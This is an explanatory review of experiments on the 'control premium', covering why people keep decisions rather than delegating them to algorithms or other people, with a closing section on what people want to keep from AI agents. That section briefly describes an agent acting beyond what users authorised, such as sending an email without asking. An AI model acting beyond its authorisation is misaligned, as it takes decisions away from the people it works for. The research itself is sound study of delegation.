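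Contestability gives better support for human involvement, but it doesn't require letting officials override every decision. A university could follow its model for most applicants and have an officer reconsider a case only when someone appeals. This would limit how many forecasts she could make worse. Appeals would also tend to give her information that makes an override worthwhile, such as that an applicant's grades fell one year because her mother was dying.

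## Do people pay to decide for themselves?

An admissions officer who insists on making the final decision may be overconfident, or she may value control for its own sake. Economists have tried to separate these explanations by measuring the control premium, the earnings people believe they are giving up to decide for themselves.

To measure that premium, researchers have to either find out what people believe about their own ability or use a task in which ability doesn't matter.

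### Subtracting what people believe

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Their 2012 working paper of the same title describes the procedure. Participants looked at ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from their partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They learned about the bets afterwards. For each bet, they saw two of their estimates, such as 60% for their own answer and 65% for the partner's, and chose which answer could earn them $20. They didn't see the questions again, so they had only the estimates to guide them.

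Given those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. Participants did so in 64.9%. If their beliefs had been accurate, the money-only figure would have been about 50%, since a participant's own question was as likely to be the better bet as the worse one. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about 6 points of the excess over 50%, and a preference for betting on oneself accounts for another 8 or 9. On average, participants gave up 8–15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

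Those percentages come from the prices at which people switched. In the working paper, 69 of 84 participants behaved as if they had a fixed price, betting on themselves until the partner's chance of success exceeded their own by a certain number of points. The average was 3 to 6 points, depending on how the researchers treated people whose choices fitted a range of prices. Each point was worth 20 cents, so control was worth between $0.62 and $1.19, compared with average earnings of about $8. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 had a price of zero, 18 paid to bet on themselves and 6 paid to avoid it. When the two estimated chances of success were more than 20 points apart, nearly everyone chose the better bet.

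People in the working paper's main groups, who chose with their own estimates on the screen, bet on themselves 60% of the time. Another 22 people, who chose between two questions without estimating anything, bet on themselves 65% of the time. Seeing their estimates may have made people less willing to bet on themselves, although the difference was only borderline significant.

A premium of this size could explain much of the resistance to the model in the 2015 admissions experiments, though not the reluctance to bet on the model over a stranger. By their own estimates, participants who had seen both forecasters perform would earn about 14% less if they bet on themselves. Many people would accept that loss if they valued control as much as the quiz participants did.

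People's estimates of their ability at a quiz are hard to check one question at a time. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) instead used a task at which nobody could do better than chance. Fifty people chose repeatedly between two coloured shapes, one of which supposedly led to a better outcome. In some rounds the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one nothing, and in others the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one £10. The researchers told participants to look for rules, "if any", but the outcomes were random.

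After 120 practice rounds, participants could leave each new choice to an adviser. They knew the advisers were algorithms and saw each one's success rate and fee. With £10 to win, using an adviser that is right 80% of the time and charges £1 earns about £7 a round on average, compared with £5 for guessing. The researchers set the success rates and fees so that delegating was worth the fee in half of the rounds.

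Participants delegated in only 29% of rounds, whether they stood to gain or to lose. When delegating would have paid more, they still chose for themselves nearly half the time. They made the opposite mistake, delegating when they should have chosen for themselves, only about 5% of the time. With gains at stake, they did not become as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves until the adviser was worth £8.15, £3.15 more than guessing.

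Part of that £3.15 came from overconfidence, because participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time on average. Adjusting for each person's belief about their own accuracy reduces the premium from £3.15 to £2.50 for gains and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses. These are the prices at which people would switch. They actually gave up less, about 70p a round.

The £2.50 is more than two-fifths of what participants expected to earn by choosing for themselves, far above the 8–15% in the quiz experiment. It probably reflects more than a preference for control. Participants estimated their average accuracy only once, at the end. Someone who thinks she is right 57% of the time may feel sure about some pairs of shapes and decide those herself, which looks like paying for control but follows from her beliefs about her accuracy. Every adviser was an algorithm, so anyone who disliked algorithms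 would also have seemed to value control.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that participants knew they were losing money, because participants' estimates of how accurately they delegated were right on average. But a participant can sense that she gets about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing which ones, or knowing that nearly all her mistakes come from delegating too little. Individual estimates also correlated only loosely with actual accuracy (.27 for gains and .38 for losses).

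### When the stated beliefs are themselves inflated

Subtracting the effect of people's beliefs works only if they report those beliefs truthfully. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) argues that the usual way of paying for honest estimates fails to elicit them if people like being in control.

Under this method, which Owens and colleagues used, a participant states her chance p of answering correctly. A computer then draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is below p, she wins the prize if her answer is correct. If x is above p, she gets a lottery ticket that wins with probability x. A participant who cares only about money does best by telling the truth. But suppose that winning through her own answer is worth an extra fraction c of the prize to her, and that she really believes her chance is b. Then:

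value of reporting p = p × b × (1 + c) + (1 − p²) / 2

The first part is what she expects when her own answer decides, and the second is what she expects from the lottery tickets. The total is highest when p = b × (1 + c). If she believes her chance is 50% and c is 0.18, she should report 59%, because a higher report makes her own answer more likely to decide.

Benoît and colleagues tested this with 610 students, who estimated their chance of finishing in the top half on a quiz. Half of them faced the usual method. The others chose between betting on the quiz and betting on how they had done at a visual task, so they were betting on themselves either way and had little reason to exaggerate. The average estimate was 64% under the usual method and 55% under the new one, so more than two-thirds of what would normally be counted as overconfidence was something else.

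This objection strengthens the case for a control premium. If the quiz participants in the experiment by Owens and colleagues overstated their own chances because they liked betting on themselves, some bets that looked like overconfidence reflected a taste for control. Someone who inflates her estimate by exactly as much as she values control will even seem to care only about money. The correction may be small, though. When Benoît and colleagues tried both methods on questions from the earlier quiz, the usual method produced estimates only 3 percentage points higher.

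In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues gave 196 students in Amsterdam a quiz and then asked them to bet on where they had finished, some on the top half and others on the bottom half. Both bets depended on the student's own performance, so students who liked betting on themselves should have exaggerated the chance of whichever result they were betting on. But the two groups' answers implied almost the same chance of a top-half finish, 66% and 68%. From both experiments, the researchers conclude that people like winning by doing well and dislike winning by doing badly. Some of the premium in quiz experiments may therefore reflect pride in one's ability. An officer could feel that pride in her forecasts without caring who makes the final decision.

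### Taking ability out of the decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) uses a game that needs no skill. One player, the principal, starts with the right to make a decision and can pass it to another player, the agent. Whoever holds the right chooses one of two projects and an "effort" between 0 and 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. More effort costs more points, and in one version the cost is 0.01 times the square of the effort. The principal earns 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's preferred project succeeds and 100 if the chosen project fails.

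The principal first states the minimum effort the agent must have chosen for her to give up the decision, without knowing what the agent chose. If the agent's effort meets her minimum, the agent decides, and otherwise she does. Her best policy is to state the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. If she would accept 50 but demands 60, she will keep the decision when the agent has chosen 55, although she would rather have given it up. This is her best policy whatever she expects the agent to do, so the researchers don't have to measure her beliefs.

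She also chooses the project and effort that will apply if she keeps the decision. Her choices define two gambles. She faces the control gamble if she keeps the decision, and the delegation gamble if she delegates and the agent does no more than meet her minimum and picks the project that suits the agent.

Suppose she cares only about average payoffs and chooses an effort of 60 for herself, which costs 36 points. The agent pays for their own effort.

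| Gamble | Chance of success | Points if it succeeds | Points if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the decision | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| She delegates at a minimum of 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| She delegates at a minimum of 60 | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

If she doesn't care who decides, she should set her minimum at 40, where both gambles are worth 136 points. If she demands 60, she is treating a gamble worth 136 points with control as equal to one worth 154 without it, so control must be worth 18 points to her.

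Most people dislike risk, so average payoffs don't show what a gamble is worth to them. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore asked for each gamble's certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment a participant would accept in its place. The computer drew a sure payment at random. If it was at least as large as the amount she had named, she received it, and if not, she played the gamble, so she had nothing to gain by naming a false amount. The gambles appeared in random order with no mention of the game or of who had decided anything. Then:

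intrinsic value of control = certainty equivalent of the delegation gamble − certainty equivalent of the control gamble

Like the game, each gamble also listed another participant's payoff. A principal's caution, generosity or envy should therefore affect her minimum in the game and her certainty equivalents in the same way.

The 69 principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more than the control gambles on average, and 83% of them placed a higher value on the delegation gambles. Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of control, so people weren't paying a small fixed sum for the pleasure of deciding. Principals valued control less when the agent's interests conflicted with their own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had kept the decision because they feared what the agent would choose.

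Bartling and colleagues checked several other explanations. People who were more averse to losses in a separate test did not value control more, which suggests that principals did not value it simply because giving up a right they already held felt like a loss. Principals also did not seem to think they could influence luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own gambles. They saw the consequences of keeping and delegating control side by side and could change their choices before confirming them, though some may still have been confused by such a complicated game.

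A more serious worry is that people may take more risk in a game than when they put a price on a gamble. Comparing the gambles' average payoffs is one way to check, because these depend only on choices in the game. On average, the delegation gambles paid 7.1% more than the control gambles, which is well below 16.7% but still clearly above zero. The 7.1% figure may be too low for people who dislike risk. A principal who delegates doesn't pay for any effort, so she loses less if the project fails. If she dislikes risk, she should therefore have accepted a delegation gamble with a lower average payoff than the control gamble's.

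### Replacing the other person with a program

A principal who delegates in this game lets another person control her earnings and gives up control over that person's earnings. A principal who pays to keep the decision might want to avoid depending on someone, to have power over someone or to carry out her own decision. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan to find out which.

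They assigned each principal to one of three kinds of agent. Some faced a person, as in Zurich. Others faced a computer program, with nobody else affected. The rest faced a program that made decisions on behalf of a passive person, who received the agent's payoff. The table shows the average value of control for 274 principals, in points, after adjusting for characteristics such as gender and attitude to losses. A hundred points were worth €2.50 in France and ¥300 in Japan.

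| Who decides if the principal delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program, with nobody else affected | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A program acting for a passive person | 42.4 | 31.4 |

To estimate the wish for independence from others, Ferreira and colleagues subtracted the row for a program that acts for a passive person from the "person" row. In both cases the principal can have power over another person, but only in the "person" row can another person decide for her. The difference was −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan. To estimate the wish for power, they used the difference between the two program rows, which was 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level.

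People still valued control when the only other decision-maker was a program and the decision affected nobody else. The researchers call this remaining value self-reliance, a desire to implement one's own decision. It was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan, and it was the only significant motive in either country. The researchers had expected independence and power to matter too.

The result suggests that the admissions officer could be reluctant to hand a decision to a formula even though no colleague would gain authority over her. But unlike a good formula, the program in this experiment always chose the project that was worse for the principal, or at best equally good, and it picked its effort at random between 0 and 100. The principals knew this. Their minimum protected them from low draws, so the method still measures what control was worth to them. It doesn't show what they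 would have paid to keep a decision from an algorithm that was better at making it, and their refusals weren't algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

They might also have been paying to avoid randomness. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues ran further sessions with 172 principals in Rennes and Osaka. In some of these sessions, the program chose the same effort level (50 or 60) 95% of the time. If people had been paying to avoid randomness, control should have been worth much less against this predictable program. In Osaka it was worth about 33 points, compared with 33 to 39 against random programs. In Rennes it was worth 38 or 47 points, more than the 32 to 35 against random programs.

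The subtraction also assumes that people don't mind whether a person or a program decides. In Japan, students valued control about twice as much when a program would otherwise decide as when a person would, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that Japanese students may have slightly disliked independence and power. A dislike of leaving decisions to programs would produce the same figures, and would mean that the 40.9 points overstate self-reliance. The French figures show no such dislike. Delegation experiments from 2025 with both AI and human agents test the assumption more directly.

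The measured value of control may also be too low when the agent is a person. The delegation gamble assumes that agents pick the project that suits them, but human agents in France picked the principal's preferred project in 32% of the games where the choice mattered. A principal who expected such kindness would have demanded less effort, which would have lowered the measured value of control and hidden some wish for independence. However, French principals demanded about the same minimum effort from people as from programs, 62 compared with 65, so they don't seem to have expected much kindness.

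### Regret, ambiguity and enjoyment

Some people might keep a decision because they would regret trusting the wrong adviser, and others might delegate it to avoid regretting a bad choice of their own. If the second kind of regret were stronger, people should delegate more when they stand to lose money. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no difference in delegation between gains and losses. But their participants didn't learn the results of the delegation rounds, so they had little to regret, and people may behave differently when they find out about their mistakes.

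Ambiguity is a more obvious problem in the quiz experiment. People usually know more about their own ability than about a stranger's, and many avoid bets whose odds are unclear. Owens and colleagues therefore told some participants how confident the partner was. They told others the partner's confidence, the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered the question correctly. The average price of control rose as people learned more, from about 2 points for those who knew nothing to almost 6 for those who knew most. Yet in the group that knew most, the overall share of bets on oneself was almost exactly what the estimates justified. The price comparison had fewer than 30 people in each group, and a few who often bet against themselves pulled the overall share down, so the quiz alone can't settle whether people bet on themselves to avoid ambiguity. Ambiguity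 is less of a concern in the other experiments, because the shape-choosers saw each adviser's exact success rate and the principals set the worst odds they would accept.

Enjoyment of the task is easier to rule out in most cases. Everyone took the whole quiz whichever way they bet, and every principal chose a project and an effort level before learning who would decide. Control made these choices count but didn't give people anything more to do. Only the experiment with shapes made people who delegated sit and watch a message saying the adviser was choosing, which may be another reason the premium there was so large.

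Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, tested whether people still pay for control when no third party would otherwise have it. The question came from electricity contracts that pay households to let the supplier switch off their air conditioning when power is short. In the laboratory, 180 Cornell students earned a dollar for each hidden word they found. They had 30 seconds to search and could pay to have 60 instead, which raised the average number of words found from 3.6 to 7.3. On average, they were willing to pay up to $2.66 for the extra time.

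Korting then offered them a lottery with an 80% chance of being allowed to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance of not being allowed to buy it at all. Participants named the highest flat fee they would rather face for certain. For someone who would pay up to $2.66 and has no taste for control, that fee is:

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53

The answers were higher than this calculation predicts for each person. After allowing for the extra weight that people give to small probabilities, the control premium was 29 cents, or 17%. Doubling the chance of losing the option raised it to 53 cents (32%), and doubling the stakes raised it to 59 cents (21%). The premium arose without an agent to distrust, a conflict of interest or doubt about what losing control would mean, so none of these is necessary for it. However, the sample was selective because Korting dropped another 137 people under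 rules set in advance, for reasons such as rushing or giving inconsistent answers.

As a check, Korting compared this lottery with one that carried a 20% chance of a high price instead of a ban. A participant who won't pay the high price goes without the extra time, just as she would under a ban. People still paid more to avoid the ban when the high price was close to the most they would pay, but the difference soon disappeared when the price was clearly too high. Participants also named fees about 8% too high for the high-price lottery when they were willing to pay the high price and so had no option at risk. Subtracting that error leaves a lower bound of 9% for the control premium.

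In a later, hypothetical question, Korting set the high price two cents above the most each participant had said she would pay. About 70% still preferred the high price to the ban. One explained, "I get the option to upgrade or not, even if I chose not to". Others called the ban riskier. They had some reason to, since the average amount people would pay for the extra time had risen from $2.66 to $2.89 during the experiment. Someone whose valuation can change by 23 cents in a few minutes has a practical reason to keep an option that is two cents too expensive, so some of the premium has instrumental value for her.

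## Is the wish to keep control directed at algorithms in particular?

An admissions officer who objects to machines should defer more readily to a colleague than to a formula that forecasts equally well, while one who wants to decide personally should resist both.

Two other motives complicate the test. An overconfident officer will also resist both, because she thinks she forecasts better than either. An officer who is wary of depending on other people, because they can be careless or have their own aims, will find the formula easier to accept. The last column of the table shows what each officer should choose if she has to give the decision to one or the other.

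| Motive | Formula or herself | Equally good colleague or herself | Formula or colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of machines | Herself | Colleague | Colleague |
| Wish to decide personally | Herself | Herself | No preference |
| Overconfidence | Herself | Herself | No preference |
| Wariness of other people | Formula | Herself | Formula |

### A right to adjust another person's forecasts

Dietvorst and colleagues ran a version of this test to supplement their adjustment experiments. They offered 2,014 people the forecasts of either a statistical algorithm or an earlier participant with no special expertise. They told everyone that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some people had to use the forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to five percentiles.

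| Source of the forecasts | Take-up without adjustment | Take-up with adjustment | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 46% | 69% | 23 points |
| Earlier participant | 21% | 41% | 20 points |

The researchers found no difference between the two increases (p = .996). That p-value seems high for a three-point gap, but it would make sense if they compared odds (the number of people who accept for each one who refuses), because the right to adjust multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 2.6 for both sources. The three-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so the right to adjust could plausibly raise take-up by 11 points more for the algorithm than for the person, or by 5 points less.

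People therefore like being able to adjust forecasts whether a person or an algorithm makes them. The right to adjust helped just as much when the forecasts came from an earlier participant, which counts against the idea that people accept an adjustable model because adjustment puts a human in charge of a machine.

The levels of take-up are more surprising than the increases. People were more than twice as likely to accept the algorithm's forecasts as those of a person with the same average error. Even when they couldn't adjust the algorithm's forecasts, they accepted them about as often (46%) as a person's forecasts that they could adjust (41%).

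These figures also limit how common a dislike of machines could have been. Without the right to adjust, 54% refused the algorithm and 79% refused the person. If the groups were alike, between 33% and 54% of people would have refused both. At most 21% would have refused only the algorithm, as we would expect of someone who objects to machines, and at least 25% would have refused only the person.

The low take-up of the person's forecasts need not reflect distrust of people, though. Someone who hears that an ordinary participant was off by 17.5 percentiles may conclude that she could do as well herself. The same figure for a statistical model tells her nothing about her own ability. (She would probably have been wrong, judging by how people who relied on themselves did in the main experiments.)

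The experiment also does not show that people value control for its own sake. The two sources had the same average error, so being allowed to adjust a forecast by up to five percentiles was about equally useful with either one, and someone who cared only about her bonus would have wanted it equally in both cases. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to make adjustments because they expected both sources to make mistakes. If so, people should not want to adjust a source they expect to make no mistakes, just as the officer does not want to adjust a calculator's total. People who value control for its own sake should want to even then.

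### Delegating hiring and forecasting decisions

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf report two paid laboratory experiments that directly compared people's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Each participant indicated their willingness separately for both agents. One experiment involved hiring, which the researchers class as a social decision, and the other involved forecasting, which they class as analytical. The experiments also differed in how many decisions participants faced.

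Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. They say organisations that want people to use algorithms should address concerns about control instead of concentrating on building trust.

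The refusals are hard to explain by a preference for humans, since the same people were even more reluctant to hand the decision to a person. In their supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues also found more reluctance to hand the decision to a person than to an algorithm, using a different task and separate groups of participants.

It's harder to show that the remaining reluctance is a preference for autonomy. Suppose the officer names the lowest payment she would accept for handing over the decision:

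price for the formula = k + m

price for the colleague = k + h

Here k is what she wants for giving up the decision to anyone, m is what she adds because the formula is a machine, and h is what she adds because the colleague is another person. If she asks for $3 to let the formula decide and $4 to let the colleague decide, we know only that h is $1 more than m. She may have no objection to machines, with k = 3, m = 0 and h = 1. But k = 1, m = 2 and h = 3 would produce the same prices. In that case, most of her resistance to the formula comes from a dislike of machines, and she dislikes depending on a colleague even more.

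People may also be reluctant to delegate in general for reasons other than a wish for autonomy. Participants knew that the agents performed better, but the earlier experiments on beliefs and on stock forecasts suggest that people often give such information too little weight. A participant who hears that an agent does better than most people may think she is an exception, and this overconfidence would lead her to refuse both agents. Ruling this out would require measuring what each participant expected.

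Careless answers could have a similar effect. If delegating is always the better choice, every mistake counts as too little delegation. Suppose 20 of 100 participants answer at random and the other 80 delegate. About 10 will fail to delegate to the AI and about 10 will fail to delegate to the human, although nobody wants control. The experiment with coloured shapes avoided this problem by making delegation the better choice in only half the rounds, and people still delegated too little. Carelessness therefore can't explain all such results, but it may explain part of this one.

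Another possibility is that people are attached to their own work, which Kotzian and colleagues say explains much of what looks like algorithm aversion. Someone who wants her own work to count will refuse to delegate to a human for the same reason she refuses to delegate to an AI, and it will look as though she wants authority.

### Are people just as wary of other people?

A human delegate is a good benchmark only if people have no special reason to avoid one. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) builds on earlier research showing that people delegate too little to other humans, often leaving themselves worse off. Its three studies found that people preferred delegating to AI over humans, especially when a decision could lead to losses.

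The third study offers a clue about the reason, because people who could see how the delegate made decisions delegated more to humans but not to AI. If people held back only because they wanted to decide for themselves, learning how another person decides shouldn't have made them more willing to delegate. Some of their reluctance must have come from uncertainty about what that person would do, which belongs in h. Other experiments with a human delegate may therefore overstate the general wish for control.

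*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2022) reports an online experiment in which finance professionals and members of the public could delegate investment decisions to an agent. These clients were most willing to delegate to an algorithm, less willing to delegate to a professional whose pay was aligned with their interests, and least willing to delegate to a professional on a fixed fee. Delegating to any of these agents meant giving up the decision, so the difference between the two professionals must reflect something other than control, most likely what clients expected each to do with their money.

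Clients who made better decisions themselves delegated less often, as we would expect if they kept control partly to get better results. Those who trusted the agents more, or were more inclined to shift blame to others, delegated more. Giving up control can appeal to people because it lets them avoid blame. An officer who dreads explaining a bad admission may be glad to let a colleague or a formula decide, and may prefer whichever is easier to blame.

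Equal accuracy is also hard to convey, because people have their own ideas about what humans and machines are good at. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes one solution. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a third person's pay. Some could delegate to another participant and others to a machine, which the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. Before choosing, participants saw how the agent had performed. This design removes most differences in expected accuracy, but the two agents still differ in other ways. Because someone else's money was at stake, participants may also have cared about who would take the blame.

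In a study by Ferreira and colleagues, principals paid to keep control even when the only alternative was a computer program. Wariness of other people can't explain this, though some dislike of programs might.

### Choices between two delegates

When people can't keep the decision, k drops out and only the difference between m and h remains. Germann and Merkle gave investors this kind of choice and found no strong preference, which suggests that machines and people were about equally acceptable as delegates, at least for investing.

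In Zurich, Sele and Chugunova let participants choose between a human and an algorithm as the source of test-score estimates, and participants chose the algorithm about twice as often. Neither experiment shows a general dislike of machines. Still, a third of the choices in Zurich went to the human although the algorithm was about equally accurate, so some participants may well have disliked using a machine.

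For *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers side by side. The experiments were set in finance and romance, and they varied how much control each decision-maker left to the user and how large the benefits were.

This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers infer the importance of each feature from many choices between bundles of features. In a simple version, the value of an option might be:

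value = a × (say left to the user) + b × (benefit) + g × (1 if the decision-maker is human, 0 if not)

The ratio a/b shows how much benefit a person would give up for more say, and g shows whether she prefers a human when everything else is equal. Suppose the officer chooses a colleague who consults her over a formula that doesn't, even though the colleague picks successful students 60% of the time and the formula 70%. She may value being consulted, or she may prefer humans. If she also chooses a formula that consults her over a colleague who doesn't, being consulted is the more likely reason.

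Schaap and Bosse found only limited evidence that people reject algorithms by default. How much say people kept and what benefits they could expect both mattered, and their relative importance depended on the context. A single control premium for all decisions would therefore be misleading. Someone may hand over control of her savings for a slightly higher return but refuse to let anyone choose her partner, however good the predicted match is.

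The side-by-side format may also help explain why the limit on adjustments made so little difference in the earlier experiments, where each participant knew of only one limit. How much say people have does seem to matter when they can compare options that give them more or less of it. But Schaap and Bosse asked people to evaluate decision-makers described to them, while Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for the accuracy of real forecasts, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

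### What people want to keep from AI agents

When an AI model forecasts a student's grades, the officer still has to act on the forecast. AI agents can also act, for example by booking a flight or sending an email. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 such tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave about 2,600 judgements, roughly 58 per task.

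People were more willing to let an agent handle communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional tasks. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less when they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors, though these concerns may have had an effect by lowering trust.

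In their own words, many respondents described letting the agent do much of the work while a human stays involved, supervises or has the last word. Wheeler and colleagues therefore argue that delegation involves more than one choice, because someone can give up the work and keep the authority. The officer might let an agent read the files, rank the applicants and draft the letters, but insist on approving each letter before the agent sends it.

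The concern about fulfilment suggests that people may also want to keep doing the activity itself. Someone who enjoys cooking may want to cook dinner even if an agent would serve exactly the dish she would have chosen. Approving the menu and letting the agent cook wouldn't satisfy her, but it should satisfy someone who only wants authority.

These are stated preferences, and respondents gave up nothing by asking to make the final decision. Someone who says in a survey that they want to approve every booking may stop checking after ten routine trips. The survey also compared trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, but its questions about leadership concerned the AI. Many people would also want to approve a human travel agent's booking before paying for it, so wanting to approve an AI's decisions doesn't necessarily reflect a wish to control machines in particular.

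Wheeler and colleagues cite two other surveys that suggest a widespread wish for more control over AI. In one, from 2025, a majority of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In the other, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. They may have wanted this because they know something about their jobs that the experts don't, or because they want to protect their jobs, rather than because they value control for its own sake.

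People may also object to an agent that does its task well but does more than they authorised. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands, treats this as a separate source of dissatisfaction from errors in the agent's work. Larger experiments could usefully make the same distinction. If an agent sends exactly the email the officer would have sent, but without asking her, the result is the same as if she had approved it. Any annoyance she feels must come from not being asked, or from fear of what the agent may do next time.

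#### Telling an agent what to choose

One practical reason to keep the final decision is that it can be hard to tell an agent what you want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent did what she asked, but she had not thought to rule out long layovers.

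In one paid experiment, 267 people chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. The researchers gave one copy of the model only a person's past choices and another copy only the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with past choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with instructions 71%. With only two past choices, the model predicted as accurately as it did with the instructions.

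Participants also had to pick which of the two copies would choose for them. They tended to pick the one they thought was better, but they did not pick the one that was actually better significantly more often than chance. People are evidently poor judges of which way of directing an agent gets them what they want. The main obstacle seems to be putting preferences into words, because instructions written by an AI model did about as well as the past choices.

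Participants in this experiment couldn't refuse the AI, so the experiment doesn't measure a wish to keep control. The bonus depended on one of four sets of decisions, drawn at random, and an AI had made three of them. But the results do show why someone who cares only about outcomes might want to check an agent's decisions. Even the better copy would have chosen differently from the person in three or four of 13 cases.

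In the lottery experiment that TWI describes, clearly fewer people delegated to the algorithm that tried to infer their own choices than to the one that picked the highest average payoff. If people mainly wanted decisions to remain their own, they should have preferred the algorithm that imitated them. The researchers could rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason for the difference. Participants may have doubted that a program could read their preferences, or disliked having it try. Either way, preserving their preferences in the result was not enough to make them give up the decision.

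### Where people resist the machine in particular

Some evidence suggests that people resist machines in particular. If the seven-point rise that Sele and Chugunova found is real, people want to check machines more than they want to check other people. Dietvorst and colleagues instead found equal increases. Their larger sample makes their result more convincing, but the two experiments offered different alternatives, so both results could be right.

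High stakes may also make people warier of algorithms. In a framing experiment, Spiwoks and other researchers at Ostfalia University found that algorithm aversion became more common as the consequences of a decision grew more serious. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that when people could lose something, they were less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert.

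This seems to contradict Candrian and Scherer, who found that the preference for AI was especially strong when losses were possible. Both findings could hold if possible losses make people more reluctant to delegate to anyone. Suppose they reduce the share of people who delegate from 60% to 50% for an AI and from 50% to 30% for a human. Fewer people would delegate to the AI, but its lead over the human would grow from 10 percentage points to 20. Whether this happened depends on how people in each experiment would have behaved with the other kind of delegate.

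Medicine is the best-known case, but research on uniqueness neglect suggests that patients mainly fear a computer will overlook something unusual about them.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral choice. Participants delegated it significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person, even though people say that machines shouldn't make moral decisions.

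People may do this without trusting an AI's morals. Another person would have to live with having made a painful choice, but a program would not. A participant could think that humans should make moral decisions and still prefer not to impose this one on a stranger. The experiments do show that a stated objection to machines poorly predicts what people will do when the decision is theirs.

The pooled studies, though, don't clearly show that people resist machines in surveys and accept them when something is at stake. The surveys on medicine and morality also differ from the delegation experiments because they mostly measure what people think of somebody else handing a decision to a machine, rather than whether they would hand over their own.

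*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment that shows the difference between those two positions. Lenders could make a lending decision themselves or delegate it, and borrowers then chose whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. But borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, and delegation to an algorithm reduced repayment more than delegation to a human, even with the same money at stake. Borrowers explained that a lender who delegated seemed to have made little effort and taken little part in the decision.

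An admissions officer could therefore find it easier to hand her decisions to a formula than to a colleague, while her applicants would prefer the colleague. The applicants want a person to have considered them carefully, and they aren't trying to keep control of the decision because they never had it.
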